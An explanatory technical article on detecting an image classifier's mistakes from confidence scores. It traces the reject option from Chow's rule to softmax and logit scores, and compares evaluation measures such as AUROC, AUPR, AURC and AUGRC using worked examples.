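# Detecting a classifier's mistakes from its softmax confidence, logits, temperature-scaled scores and density models

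## What a misclassification detector does

A misclassification detector checks each prediction a classifier makes and either accepts or rejects it. The detector consists of a confidence score, which is any number meant to be higher when a prediction is more trustworthy, and a threshold. It accepts predictions whose scores reach the threshold and rejects the rest. What happens after a rejection depends on the application. For example, a doctor might look at a hospital scan, or a sorting machine might take another picture.

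A classifier always outputs one of its classes. A network with a thousand classes will assign one of them to a blurred photograph, a photograph of something outside all thousand classes, or pure noise. The label alone doesn't show whether it is correct, so a separate check is needed to flag mistakes.

Most of the measurements in this field come from neural networks that classify images, and these networks work in fairly similar ways. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. A final layer turns the features into logits, one raw number per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add to one. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) includes ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, among its test cases. In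 ViT-B/16, 768 features become 1,000 logits, then 1,000 softmax probabilities, and finally a single score.

### One photograph through the pipeline

As a made-up example, suppose a network classifies photographs as dog, fox or cat. For a photograph of a reddish animal in long grass, its logits are 4.0 for dog, 2.5 for fox and 0.5 for cat. Exponentiating them gives 54.6, 12.2 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum, 68.4, gives softmax probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, so the network predicts "dog". The simplest confidence score is the softmax probability of the predicted class, known as the maximum softmax probability or MSP, which here is 0.80. The detector accepts the prediction if its threshold is 0.75 and rejects it if the threshold is 0.90.

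Whether it is better to accept or reject the prediction depends on the true class, which the detector doesn't have. If the animal is a dog, rejecting the prediction wastes a correct answer. If it is a fox, accepting the prediction lets a mistake through without warning, which is known as a silent failure. A threshold can avoid both errors only if every correct prediction scores above every wrong one, which doesn't happen with real scores.

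Rejecting low-scoring predictions also discards some correct ones. If the network makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 photographs and the threshold rejects 60 predictions, 30 of them wrong, the error rate drops from 5% to about 2.1% among the remaining 940, but the user loses 30 correct predictions. Only the order of the scores matters. Squaring every score and the threshold would let through the same predictions, so a score can be useful for this job without being a believable probability.

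Nothing in the pipeline requires the score to be the MSP. Four families come up again and again, and they draw on different parts of the network:

- Softmax scores, such as the MSP, use the probabilities at the very end.
- Logit scores use the raw outputs before the softmax, for instance the largest logit (4.0 in the example) or its lead over the runner-up (1.5).
- Temperature-scaled scores use the softmax probabilities again, after dividing all the logits by one positive number T; with T = 2, the MSP of the photograph above falls from 0.80 to 0.61.
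- Density scores use a model of how probable an input, or its internal features, is under the training data.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) includes in its table of published methods a well-known density score, the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the closest class.

Density scores differ from the other scores in how much they depend on the classifier. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejectors that depend on the classifier's output from standalone rejectors that filter inputs before they reach the classifier. A standalone filter works with any classifier and can measure how unusual an input is, but it has no information about what the classifier will predict for that input. A density model of raw images is a standalone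 filter. A density model of the network's own features is somewhere in between, because it uses the classifier's internal representation of the image but typically doesn't account for how close the final decision was.

### From bank cheques to the 2016 baseline

The reject option is much older than deep learning. In 1957 C. K. Chow, of the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Chow's paper (reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) mentions a simple safeguard, in which the machine rejects a character when the second-highest output exceeds a set fraction of the highest. Chow then derives a better rule by assigning a penalty to each outcome, with a larger penalty for a misreading than for a rejection, and a larger one for a rejection than for a correct reading.

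A second paper by Chow, from 1970 and in the same collection, states the rule in the form that became standard. The machine rejects an input when the largest posterior probability, the probability of a class given what the machine has observed, falls below a threshold. For a given error rate, this rule rejects as few inputs as possible. Chow also warned that preventing one error usually takes more than one rejection, because raising the threshold also rejects some inputs that the machine would have classified correctly.

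Thresholding the MSP has the same form as Chow's rule, but Chow's proof requires the true posterior probabilities. Although softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, they don't necessarily match how often the network is right. Chow's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over, and how well the MSP works has to be measured experimentally.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports results for a network that misclassified about 5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its MSP averaged 80% on those wrong predictions. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average MSP of 91% when given random noise. These figures are badly misleading if read as probabilities, but the wrong predictions still tended to score below the correct ones, which is enough for a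 threshold to be useful.

The same paper used the MSP as the baseline for two different problems. It called them "error and success prediction", which means predicting whether the classifier will get a test example right, and "in- and out-of-distribution detection", which means detecting whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Later work has mostly kept this convenient pairing, but it also made it easy to treat the two problems as one.

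### Three kinds of input to catch

The most ordinary target is the in-distribution mistake, a wrong prediction on an input drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The misread fox above is one of these if the training set had many foxes and dogs in long grass. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives several possible causes, including an image that lacks the evidence needed to tell its class and a model that fits the data poorly. More training data does not always help. Hendrickx and colleagues point to regions where the classes overlap, so that inputs with the same features can have different true labels and no classifier can get them all right. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that classifiers rarely fit their training set perfectly, so even the training set usually contains some misclassified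 examples.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, and they can differ from it in two separate ways. Under new-class shift, the input belongs to a class the network never trained on. The dog-fox-cat network will label a raccoon as one of its three classes, all of which are wrong. Under covariate shift, the input belongs to a known class but looks different from the training examples, such as a fox in thick fog, a breed of dog missing from the training set, or a tissue sample scanned at another hospital. Researchers also grade new classes by how far they are from the training classes. In an example from Jaeger and colleagues, a classifier separates apes from bears. A meerkat is "near" OOD for this classifier because it is also an animal, while a photograph of a house number is "far" OOD.

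An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make the classifier make a mistake. Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial inputs among the reasons why a test example may differ from the training data, along with broken sensors and data that drift over time. That grouping is a little awkward because an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an alteration that gets past it too, whereas a broken sensor fails in the same way whatever detector is running. Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial inputs to a separate paper.

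### "Wrong" and "foreign" are different labels

To test a detector, a researcher needs a label for each input that marks whether the detector should have rejected it. Two such labels are in use. The failure label is 1 when the predicted class differs from the true class and 0 otherwise. The outlier label is 1 when the input comes from outside the training distribution, whatever the classifier predicted. A few invented cases for the dog-fox-cat network show where they part:

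| Photograph | Predicted class | Failure label | Outlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in a garden, clear view | fox | 0 | 0 |
| Fox half hidden by grass | dog | 1 | 0 |
| Fox in light fog, with no fog in training | fox | 0 | 1 |
| Fox in thick fog | cat | 1 | 1 |
| Raccoon | cat | 1 | 1 |

An image from a new class is always both misclassified and out-of-distribution, because the network has no correct answer to choose. The two labels differ on in-distribution images that the network misclassifies and on shifted images that it classifies correctly.

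Those disagreements are common in practice. Jaeger and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images after applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of intensity. A vision transformer, the same kind of network as ViT-B/16, classified 98.8% of the clean images and 93.2% of the corrupted ones correctly. A detector that rejected every corrupted image and no clean ones would discard about 93 correct predictions for every 7 mistakes it stopped, and it would miss every mistake on the clean images. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from camera traps, the same type of network was slightly more accurate on the shifted photographs than on the in-distribution ones (74.0% against 72.8%). Rejecting the shifted photographs would therefore catch fewer mistakes than rejecting the same number of photographs at random.

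Whether an input counts as a failure also depends on the classifier. On the same corrupted CIFAR-100 images, which cover 100 classes, the transformer was right 77.0% of the time and a smaller convolutional network only 47.4%, so the correct decision for the detector must have differed on at least about 30% of them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) builds its definitions around this dependence. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which that model is correct, and the perfect monitor as one that rejects everything outside the scope. Changing the network's weights will therefore probably change both the scope and the perfect monitor.

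The outlier label is also hard to apply under covariate shift because, unlike with a new class, there is no clear point at which an input becomes an outlier. For example, there is no agreed amount of fog that makes a photograph an outlier. Jaeger and colleagues call the matter highly subjective.

The outlier label is still useful in some settings. Some applications look for unusual data without using a classifier, so there are no predictions to be wrong. A cautious operator might also prefer to reject unfamiliar inputs even when the network classifies them correctly. The objection is to work that claims to detect a classifier's failures but tests only whether a score can detect unfamiliar data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors. The usual OOD test can even penalize a score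 for correctly flagging a mistake on an in-distribution input, because the test counts all such inputs as ones to keep.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) score each input separately on whether it is in-distribution and whether its predicted label can be trusted. They accept the prediction only if both scores pass their respective thresholds.

### Several names for nearly one task

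Misclassification detection, failure prediction, failure detection, selective classification and classification with a reject option all refer to the same basic setup of a classifier, a score and a threshold. The names reflect separate research communities more than separate problems. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), failure prediction grew out of selective classification and returned in the deep learning era as failure detection. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are related tasks that deal with unfamiliar inputs. Open-set recognition also requires classifying familiar inputs correctly.

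Li and colleagues use "failure prediction" only for in-distribution inputs, while Shin and Kim also use it for a network's errors on shifted images. A more important difference is how misclassification detection and selective classification are evaluated. Work on misclassification detection usually takes the classifier's mistakes as given and measures how well the score separates them from correct predictions. Selective classification looks at the error rate among the predictions that aren't rejected, so a more accurate classifier does better even if its score separates mistakes from correct predictions no more reliably.

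This hardly matters when two detectors share a frozen classifier, but it matters a great deal when a method retrains the network, because retraining changes which predictions are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues describe how a training method can make the classifier worse by adding mistakes that are easy to spot, and still get a better misclassification-detection result.

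## How detectors are measured with ROC and precision-recall curves

Researchers usually want to compare confidence scores before choosing a threshold, so they plot each detector's performance at every possible threshold and report the area under the curve. Several kinds of curve are in common use, and which of two detectors scores better can depend on the curve.

Ten invented predictions are enough to show how each curve works. The classifier gets eight of them right and two wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. From the highest confidence score to the lowest, they are:

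| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | right | right | **wrong** | right | right | right | right | **wrong** |

The mistake at 0.55 is at the bottom of the list, as it should be, but the mistake at 0.92 scores higher than four of the correct predictions.

### The ROC curve

At a given threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct predictions that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong predictions that it accepts. With a threshold of 0.95, the detector accepts four of the eight correct predictions and neither of the two mistakes, so the TPR is 0.5 and the FPR is 0. At 0.92 it also accepts the first mistake, which raises the FPR to 0.5. At 0.60 it accepts all eight correct predictions and still only one mistake, so the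 TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0.5. At 0.55 it accepts everything, and both rates are 1.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR against the FPR. Here its height is 0.5 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half, so the area under it, the AUROC, is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Two mistakes and eight correct predictions make 16 pairs of one mistake and one correct prediction. The mistake at 0.55 scores below all eight correct predictions and the mistake at 0.92 scores below four of them, so the correct prediction scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, or 0.75. The AUROC is therefore the chance that a random correct prediction scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5.

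Some papers, such as the image-classifier study *ShiftGuard* (2026), treat mistakes as the positive class instead. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that this doesn't change the AUROC as long as the sign of the score is also flipped.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that mistakes tend to score higher than correct predictions. Reversing the order of the ten scores above would give 0.25. Flipping the sign of such a score corrects the ranking, but the operator has to know in advance that it is reversed. A score can be useful even when its AUROC is exactly 0.5. If one of the two mistakes had the highest score and the other had the lowest, the AUROC would be 0.5, but a low threshold would catch one mistake without rejecting any correct predictions.

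Many papers also report the FPR at 95% TPR, a single point on the ROC curve that gives the share of mistakes the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the correct predictions. With only eight correct predictions, the detector has to accept all of them, so the threshold is 0.60, the detector accepts one of the two mistakes, and the FPR at 95% TPR is 50%. This figure depends heavily on the lowest-scoring correct predictions. If the correct prediction at 0.60 had scored 0.50, the detector would accept both mistakes and the figure would double to 100%, while the AUROC would only fall from 0.75 to 0.69. A larger test set reduces this effect, since the detector can reject a few correct predictions and still reach 95% TPR.

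Unlike the AUROC, this figure does depend on which class is positive. If the mistakes are positive, it becomes the share of correct predictions that the detector rejects while catching 95% of the mistakes. (For the ten predictions this also happens to be 50%.)

The choice of 95% is arbitrary. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object to a similar practice in medicine, where researchers require a fixed sensitivity, such as 90%, before looking at anything else. Meeting that requirement can take very different thresholds depending on how common the disease is and how many healthy people the model flags. The same seems true when detecting a classifier's mistakes, so the FPR at 95% TPR is best read as a convention for comparing papers.

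### The precision-recall curve

Precision and recall measure how well the detector finds one chosen class. When that class is the classifier's mistakes, the detector finds a mistake by rejecting the prediction. Recall is the share of all mistakes that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected predictions that are mistakes.

Rejecting only the prediction at 0.55 gives a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1. To catch the second mistake, the detector also has to reject every prediction up to 0.92. That makes six rejections, two of them mistakes, so recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 1/3. The area under this curve is the AUPR-error. A common way to calculate it is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each mistake, which here is (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.67.

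AUPR-success instead treats correct predictions as the positives. Precision, calculated from the top of the list down, is 1 at each of the first four correct predictions, then 5/6, 6/7, 7/8 and 8/9 at the four below the confident mistake. The average of these eight values is 0.93.

AUPR-error and AUPR-success have different chance levels, so they can't be compared directly. A score that ranks at random has a precision about equal to the share of positives at any threshold, which makes chance level 0.20 for AUPR-error and 0.80 for AUPR-success. The AUPR-error of 0.67 is therefore the larger improvement over chance, even though AUPR-success is higher.

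AUPR also depends slightly on how it is calculated. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that points on a precision-recall curve can't be joined with straight lines, unlike points on an ROC curve. Straight lines would give an AUPR-error of 0.63 for the ten predictions. The rest of this section uses average precision.

Now suppose the classifier is wrong far less often, with ten copies of each correct prediction, all with the same score as the original. There are then 80 correct predictions and still two wrong ones. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because each mistake still scores below the same fraction of the correct predictions. The AUPR-error falls to 0.52 because catching the confident mistake now means rejecting 40 correct predictions instead of four, which lowers the precision at that point from 1/3 to 2/42.

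This effect appears in Hendrycks and Gimpel's first table of results for the MSP. The figures below are percentages, with the chance level in brackets.

| Test set | Classifier's error rate | AUROC | AUPR-success | AUPR-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7 | 97 (50) | 100 (98) | 48 (1.7) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 93 (50) | 100 (95) | 43 (5) |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 87 (50) | 96 (79) | 62 (21) |

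The MSP separates mistakes from correct predictions less well on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, with the AUROC falling from 93 to 87. The AUPR-error still rises from 43 to 62, because there are four times as many mistakes to find and the chance level rises from 5 to 21. Someone reading the AUPR-error alone would wrongly conclude that the MSP finds mistakes better on CIFAR-100. AUPR-success is hardly more informative, because it is already at 100 on the two easier datasets.

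AUROC and AUPR-error are easier to reconcile when error rates are similar. In the same paper, a film review classifier has an error rate of 11.9% and a part-of-speech tagger for tweets has an error rate of 12.6%. The tagger scores higher on both AUROC (89 against 82) and AUPR-error (53 against 36).

### Which area suits rare mistakes?

A classifier worth deploying usually makes few mistakes, so the class the detector is meant to find is rare. Some researchers have long argued that AUROC is misleading in this case and that AUPR is preferable.

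The two ROC rates are fractions of separate groups, one of the positives and the other of the negatives. Saito and Rehmsmeier compare a dataset of 10 positives and 10 negatives with one of 5 positives and 15 negatives. In both, the model flags 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, which gives the same point on the ROC plot, but the precision is 0.60 in the first dataset and 0.33 in the second.

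The gap widens as positives become rarer. If a classifier makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 predictions, and a detector rejects 80 of the mistakes and 5% of the 9,900 correct predictions, then it rejects 495 correct predictions along with the 80 mistakes. Someone checking the rejections by hand would find that only about one in seven is a mistake. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) also makes the point that, with many negatives, a large number of false alarms can look like a small change in the false-alarm rate.

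Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this kind of reason for reporting AUPR alongside AUROC, and the argument is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification under severe class imbalance, calls AUROC potentially misleading in that setting and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the claim that AUPR is more informative.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that AUPR is not generally the better measure when classes are imbalanced. Their first theorem writes both areas in the same form, which makes the difference between them easy to see. Applied to misclassification detection, it works as follows:

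- For each mistake, set the threshold so that the detector only just rejects it.
- Let F be the share of correct predictions that the detector rejects at this threshold, and R the share of all predictions that it rejects.
- AUROC = 1 − the average of F over the mistakes.
- AUPR-error = 1 − accuracy × the average of F/R over the mistakes.

For the mistake at 0.55, F is 0. For the mistake at 0.92, F is 4/8 and R is 6/10. The formulas give 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for AUROC and 1 − 0.8 × 0.417 = 0.67 for AUPR-error, which match the earlier results.

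Apart from accuracy, which is fixed for a given classifier, the only difference is the division by R. Since R is small when the detector rejects only a few predictions, ranking errors among the most suspicious predictions count more in AUPR-error. Their second theorem shows that correcting one swapped pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is, but raises AUPR more when the pair is closer to the suspicious end.

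The ten predictions show this too. Take the confident mistake, which is sixth from the bottom, and move it down past the correct predictions one at a time:

| Place of the confident mistake, from the lowest score | AUROC | AUPR-error |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5th | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 4th | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 2nd | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every step adds 0.0625 to the AUROC, while the first step adds 0.03 to the AUPR-error and the last adds 0.17. This is not due to how rare the mistakes are.

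The choice between AUROC and AUPR should depend on what the detector is for. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models before their use is known, or when missed positives do more harm than false alarms. They recommend AUPR when false alarms do more harm and only the top few candidates will be examined, as when a laboratory picks molecules for an expensive trial. A misclassification detector raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct prediction. AUPR-error would therefore suit an operator who has time to review only the few most doubtful predictions, and AUROC would suit one who mainly worries about undetected mistakes.

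They also found that choosing improvements by AUPR can be unfair. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, it mostly helped the group with more positives. In the more realistic of the simulation's two versions, the ranking within the other group got worse. A detector tuned on AUPR-error might likewise improve mostly on the classes the classifier gets wrong most often, though they didn't test this.

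The belief that AUPR should be used when classes are imbalanced seems to have spread partly by repetition. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The source most often cited for it argues that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative, which is different from claiming that the *area* under it is a better way to rank models.

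That distinction seems like the right way to settle most of the dispute. Saito and Rehmsmeier's example shows why an operator needs to know the precision at the threshold in use, but it doesn't show that averaging precision over every threshold compares detectors more fairly. Van Calster and colleagues take the same position on medical models. They see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading under imbalance, and note that AUPR has no clear interpretation and changes with how common the condition is.

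They also warn that no AUROC value makes a model useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel had offered a rough scale in a footnote, with 90 to 100% as "excellent" and 50 to 60% as "fail", but called it debatable.

### Every classifier has its own mistakes

So far the classifier has stayed the same, apart from the copied predictions. When a method retrains the classifier, extra mistakes that are easy to spot can improve AUROC and AUPR, a problem that Jaeger and colleagues describe.

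This happens with the ten predictions if the one at 0.60 becomes wrong and nothing else changes. The classifier is now worse, with an accuracy of 70% instead of 80%. Yet all three areas improve:

| Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR-error | AUPR-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The new mistake has a low score, so it is easy to detect and raises the average. Jaeger and colleagues observe that AUPR-error is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier gets many images wrong. Even computing the MSP differently can make detectors harder to compare. Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the softmax outputs. The averaged outputs will probably produce a slightly different set of mistakes, which makes the test slightly different too.

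In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) measured the problem with AUPR on real networks by comparing single networks with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of 100 networks trained from different starting points. On CIFAR-10, the single networks had an average AUPR-error of 48.2% and an error rate of 8.0%, while the ensemble had an AUPR-error of 43.9% and an error rate of 6.2%. The ensemble also made fewer mistakes and had a lower AUPR-error on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

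To get around this, they used the prediction rejection ratio. It is based on a curve showing how the overall error rate falls as a hypothetical human expert corrects the mistakes, starting with the least confident predictions. The ratio is the area gained over a random order divided by the area a perfect order would gain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is random. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble scored 86.8% and the single networks 84.6%, although the single networks had the higher AUPR. Malinin and colleagues call the uncertainty estimates "perverse" when the ratio is negative.

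When each prediction is either right or wrong, this ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1. The ten predictions have a ratio of 0.5, and a negative ratio means an AUROC below 0.5. The ratio improves on AUPR because its chance level doesn't depend on the error rate. But it still has the problem that Jaeger and colleagues describe, since an extra mistake that is easy to detect raises the ratio along with the AUROC.

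A good ranking also doesn't help when a model makes too few correct predictions. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases. The best put the correct diagnosis first in only 4.6% of cases. If such a model answers 10% of the cases, at most 46% of those answers can be correct, even with a perfect ranking. The stated confidence of one of the eight models ranked its answers with an AUROC as high as 0.90, but this didn't make the model any more usable.

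### Risk and coverage

Jaeger and colleagues proposed three requirements for testing detectors. The tests should use a single measure that works for any confidence score and accounts for changes to the classifier. They should cover a realistic range of causes of failure. If the aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes, they should use the failure label, not the outlier label.

The first requirement rules out AUROC and AUPR, as well as measures such as negative log-likelihood that assess the class probabilities directly. These probability-based measures mix ranking with calibration (the agreement between confidence and accuracy), and they can't be applied to a score that isn't based on probabilities, such as a distance in feature space.

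They chose the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which comes from work on selective classification. Coverage is the share of predictions that the detector accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted ones. For the ten predictions, the risk is 0 up to a coverage of 40%. It jumps to 20% at a coverage of 50%, when the detector accepts the confident mistake, then falls gradually to 11% at a coverage of 90%. It returns to 20% when the detector accepts everything, so rejecting the least confident half would not change the error rate.

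Averaging the risk over the ten levels of coverage gives an AURC of 0.095, where lower is better. If the prediction at 0.60 becomes wrong, the AURC rises to 0.116. Unlike the other areas, the AURC gets worse when the classifier becomes less accurate.

For new-class shift, where every image from an unseen class counts as a failure, Jaeger and colleagues suggest removing ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong from the test. A score then isn't penalized for flagging them, and the result reflects how well it detects the new classes.

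Papers calculate AURC in slightly different ways. *ShiftGuard* averages the risks, as above. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range covered. This gives 0.094 for the ten predictions, or 0.085 without the division. Differences of this size disappear in a large test set, but small medical datasets are common in this field, so AURC values from different papers may not be comparable.

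### The case against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), several of whom had earlier recommended AURC, argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it gives too much weight to mistakes made with very high confidence. Such a mistake is already included at low coverage, when the detector has accepted few predictions, so it has a large effect on the risk. It is also counted in the risk at every higher level of coverage.

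In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the exact weight of each mistake in the AURC. If a fraction G of predictions have scores no higher than the mistake's score, its weight is −ln(1 − G), compared with an average weight of 1. The weight is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit towards the top.

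Traub and colleagues suggest replacing selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of *all* predictions, accepted or not. It is the chance that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. The area under the new curve is called AUGRC, and it depends only on the AUROC and the accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)² / 2

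With an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.75, this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04 / 2 = 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. The 0.02 would remain even if the ranking were perfect, because the classifier's mistakes are still accepted when coverage is high enough. The expression equals the chance that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and ranks above the second. It can't exceed 0.5, and a random score gives half the error rate, or 0.10 here.

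The next table keeps eight correct and two wrong predictions but moves the mistakes around.

| Places of the two mistakes, from the highest score | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th and 10th (the original list) | 0.75 | 0.095 | 0.060 |
| 1st and 10th | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| 4th and 6th | 0.44 | 0.174 | 0.110 |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy and AUROC, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The last row has a lower AUROC than the second but a much better AURC. Traub and colleagues built a similar example with 20 predictions, in which one system has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than another but a better AURC.

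In one real case on CIFAR-10, AURC favoured one system over a competitor that was more accurate and ranked its mistakes better. The cause was a handful of very confident mistakes out of 446. Both systems made their most confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Such mistakes may reflect problems with the dataset more than with the classifier, so AURC can magnify the effect of bad labels.

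The choice of measure can change published rankings. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three top-ranked scores on five of the datasets.

Whether the extra weight is a flaw depends on the application, though. A clinic that plans to automate only its most confident 5% of cases has good reason to worry about mistakes in that range, and would probably do better to look at the selective risk at 5% coverage than at the area under any curve. *ShiftGuard* reports the risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% alongside the AURC, which seems sensible. For comparing methods in general, AUGRC has the advantage that it always improves when either the accuracy or the AUROC improves and the other stays fixed.

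AUGRC also depends on how the area under the curve is computed. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.06 for the ten predictions. Adding up the values at the end of each step gives 0.07. The difference is proportional to the classifier's error rate, so the choice of method can change the order of two classifiers with close results, but not the order of two scores on the same classifier.

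When several detectors use the same frozen classifier, the accuracy in the AUGRC formula is constant. The detector with the highest AUROC then always has the lowest AUGRC, so AUROC is enough to rank them. AUPR-error and AURC can still rank the detectors differently, because AUPR-error gives more weight to the least confident predictions and AURC to the most confident.

Confirming small differences between scores takes a lot of labelled data. Kuboyama compared confidence scores on pretrained image classifiers, revealing the labels of 10,000 test images one at a time until it was certain which score had the best AUGRC. This took between 68% and 91% of the labels. Finding a score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best still took at least half of them.

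## Scores taken from softmax probabilities and raw logits

Most of the popular confidence scores require only a classifier's logits. They need one ordinary run of the network and no retraining, so an operator can add them to a classifier somebody else built.

Write z₁ for the largest logit, z₂ for the runner-up, and p₁ and p₂ for their softmax probabilities. The photograph of the reddish animal has logits of 4.0 (dog), 2.5 (fox) and 0.5 (cat), which give probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. With natural logarithms, its scores are:

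| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | p₁ = exp(z₁) / Σ exp(zₖ) | 0.80 |
| Softmax margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.62 |
| Negative entropy | Σ pₖ log pₖ | −0.58 |
| Negative Gini index | Σ pₖ² − 1 | −0.33 |
| Logit margin | z₁ − z₂ | 1.5 |
| Max logit | z₁ | 4.0 |
| Energy score | log Σ exp(zₖ) | 4.23 |

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, compare the first six. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score for OOD detection. (They define energy with the opposite sign and then flip it to get a confidence score.)

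Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log 3, or 1.10, when three classes share it equally. The Gini index, a similar measure, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax probabilities would differ.

With two classes, the first five scores always rank predictions in the same order, because each rises with p₁. With three or more classes, they can disagree. Suppose one photograph has probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and almost 0, and another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The MSP is the same for both. Negative entropy ranks the first photograph higher, because its probability is spread over fewer classes, while both margins rank the second higher, because its lead over the runner-up is larger. If the probabilities are right, each prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the two should rank equally,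 as they do under the MSP.

These disagreements often matter little in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also scored predictions by how far the softmax probabilities are from uniform, which gives the same ranking as negative entropy. The results were highly correlated with those of the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

### What the softmax discards

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. The logits (10, 5, 0) and (5, 0, −5) therefore give identical probabilities. The table also includes (20, 10, 0), which is double the first set.

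| Logits | MSP | Logit margin | Max logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 5 | 10 | 10.007 |
| (5, 0, −5) | 0.993 | 5 | 5 | 5.007 |
| (20, 10, 0) | 0.99995 | 10 | 20 | 20.00005 |

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Scaling the logits does, but the change is small when the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is already near 1. For example, doubling the logits can raise the max logit from 10 to 20 but the MSP only from 0.993 to 0.99995.

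This lost information may help detect unfamiliar inputs. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, so an image with weak features tends to get small logits. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, cite earlier findings that images from unseen classes tend to have smaller feature vectors than those from the training classes. They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and measured how well each score separated images of these classes from images of the remaining ones. With the same training recipe, replacing the MSP with the max logit raised the AUROC from 90.1 to 93.6 on CIFAR-10, but only from 82.7 to 83.0 on TinyImageNet.

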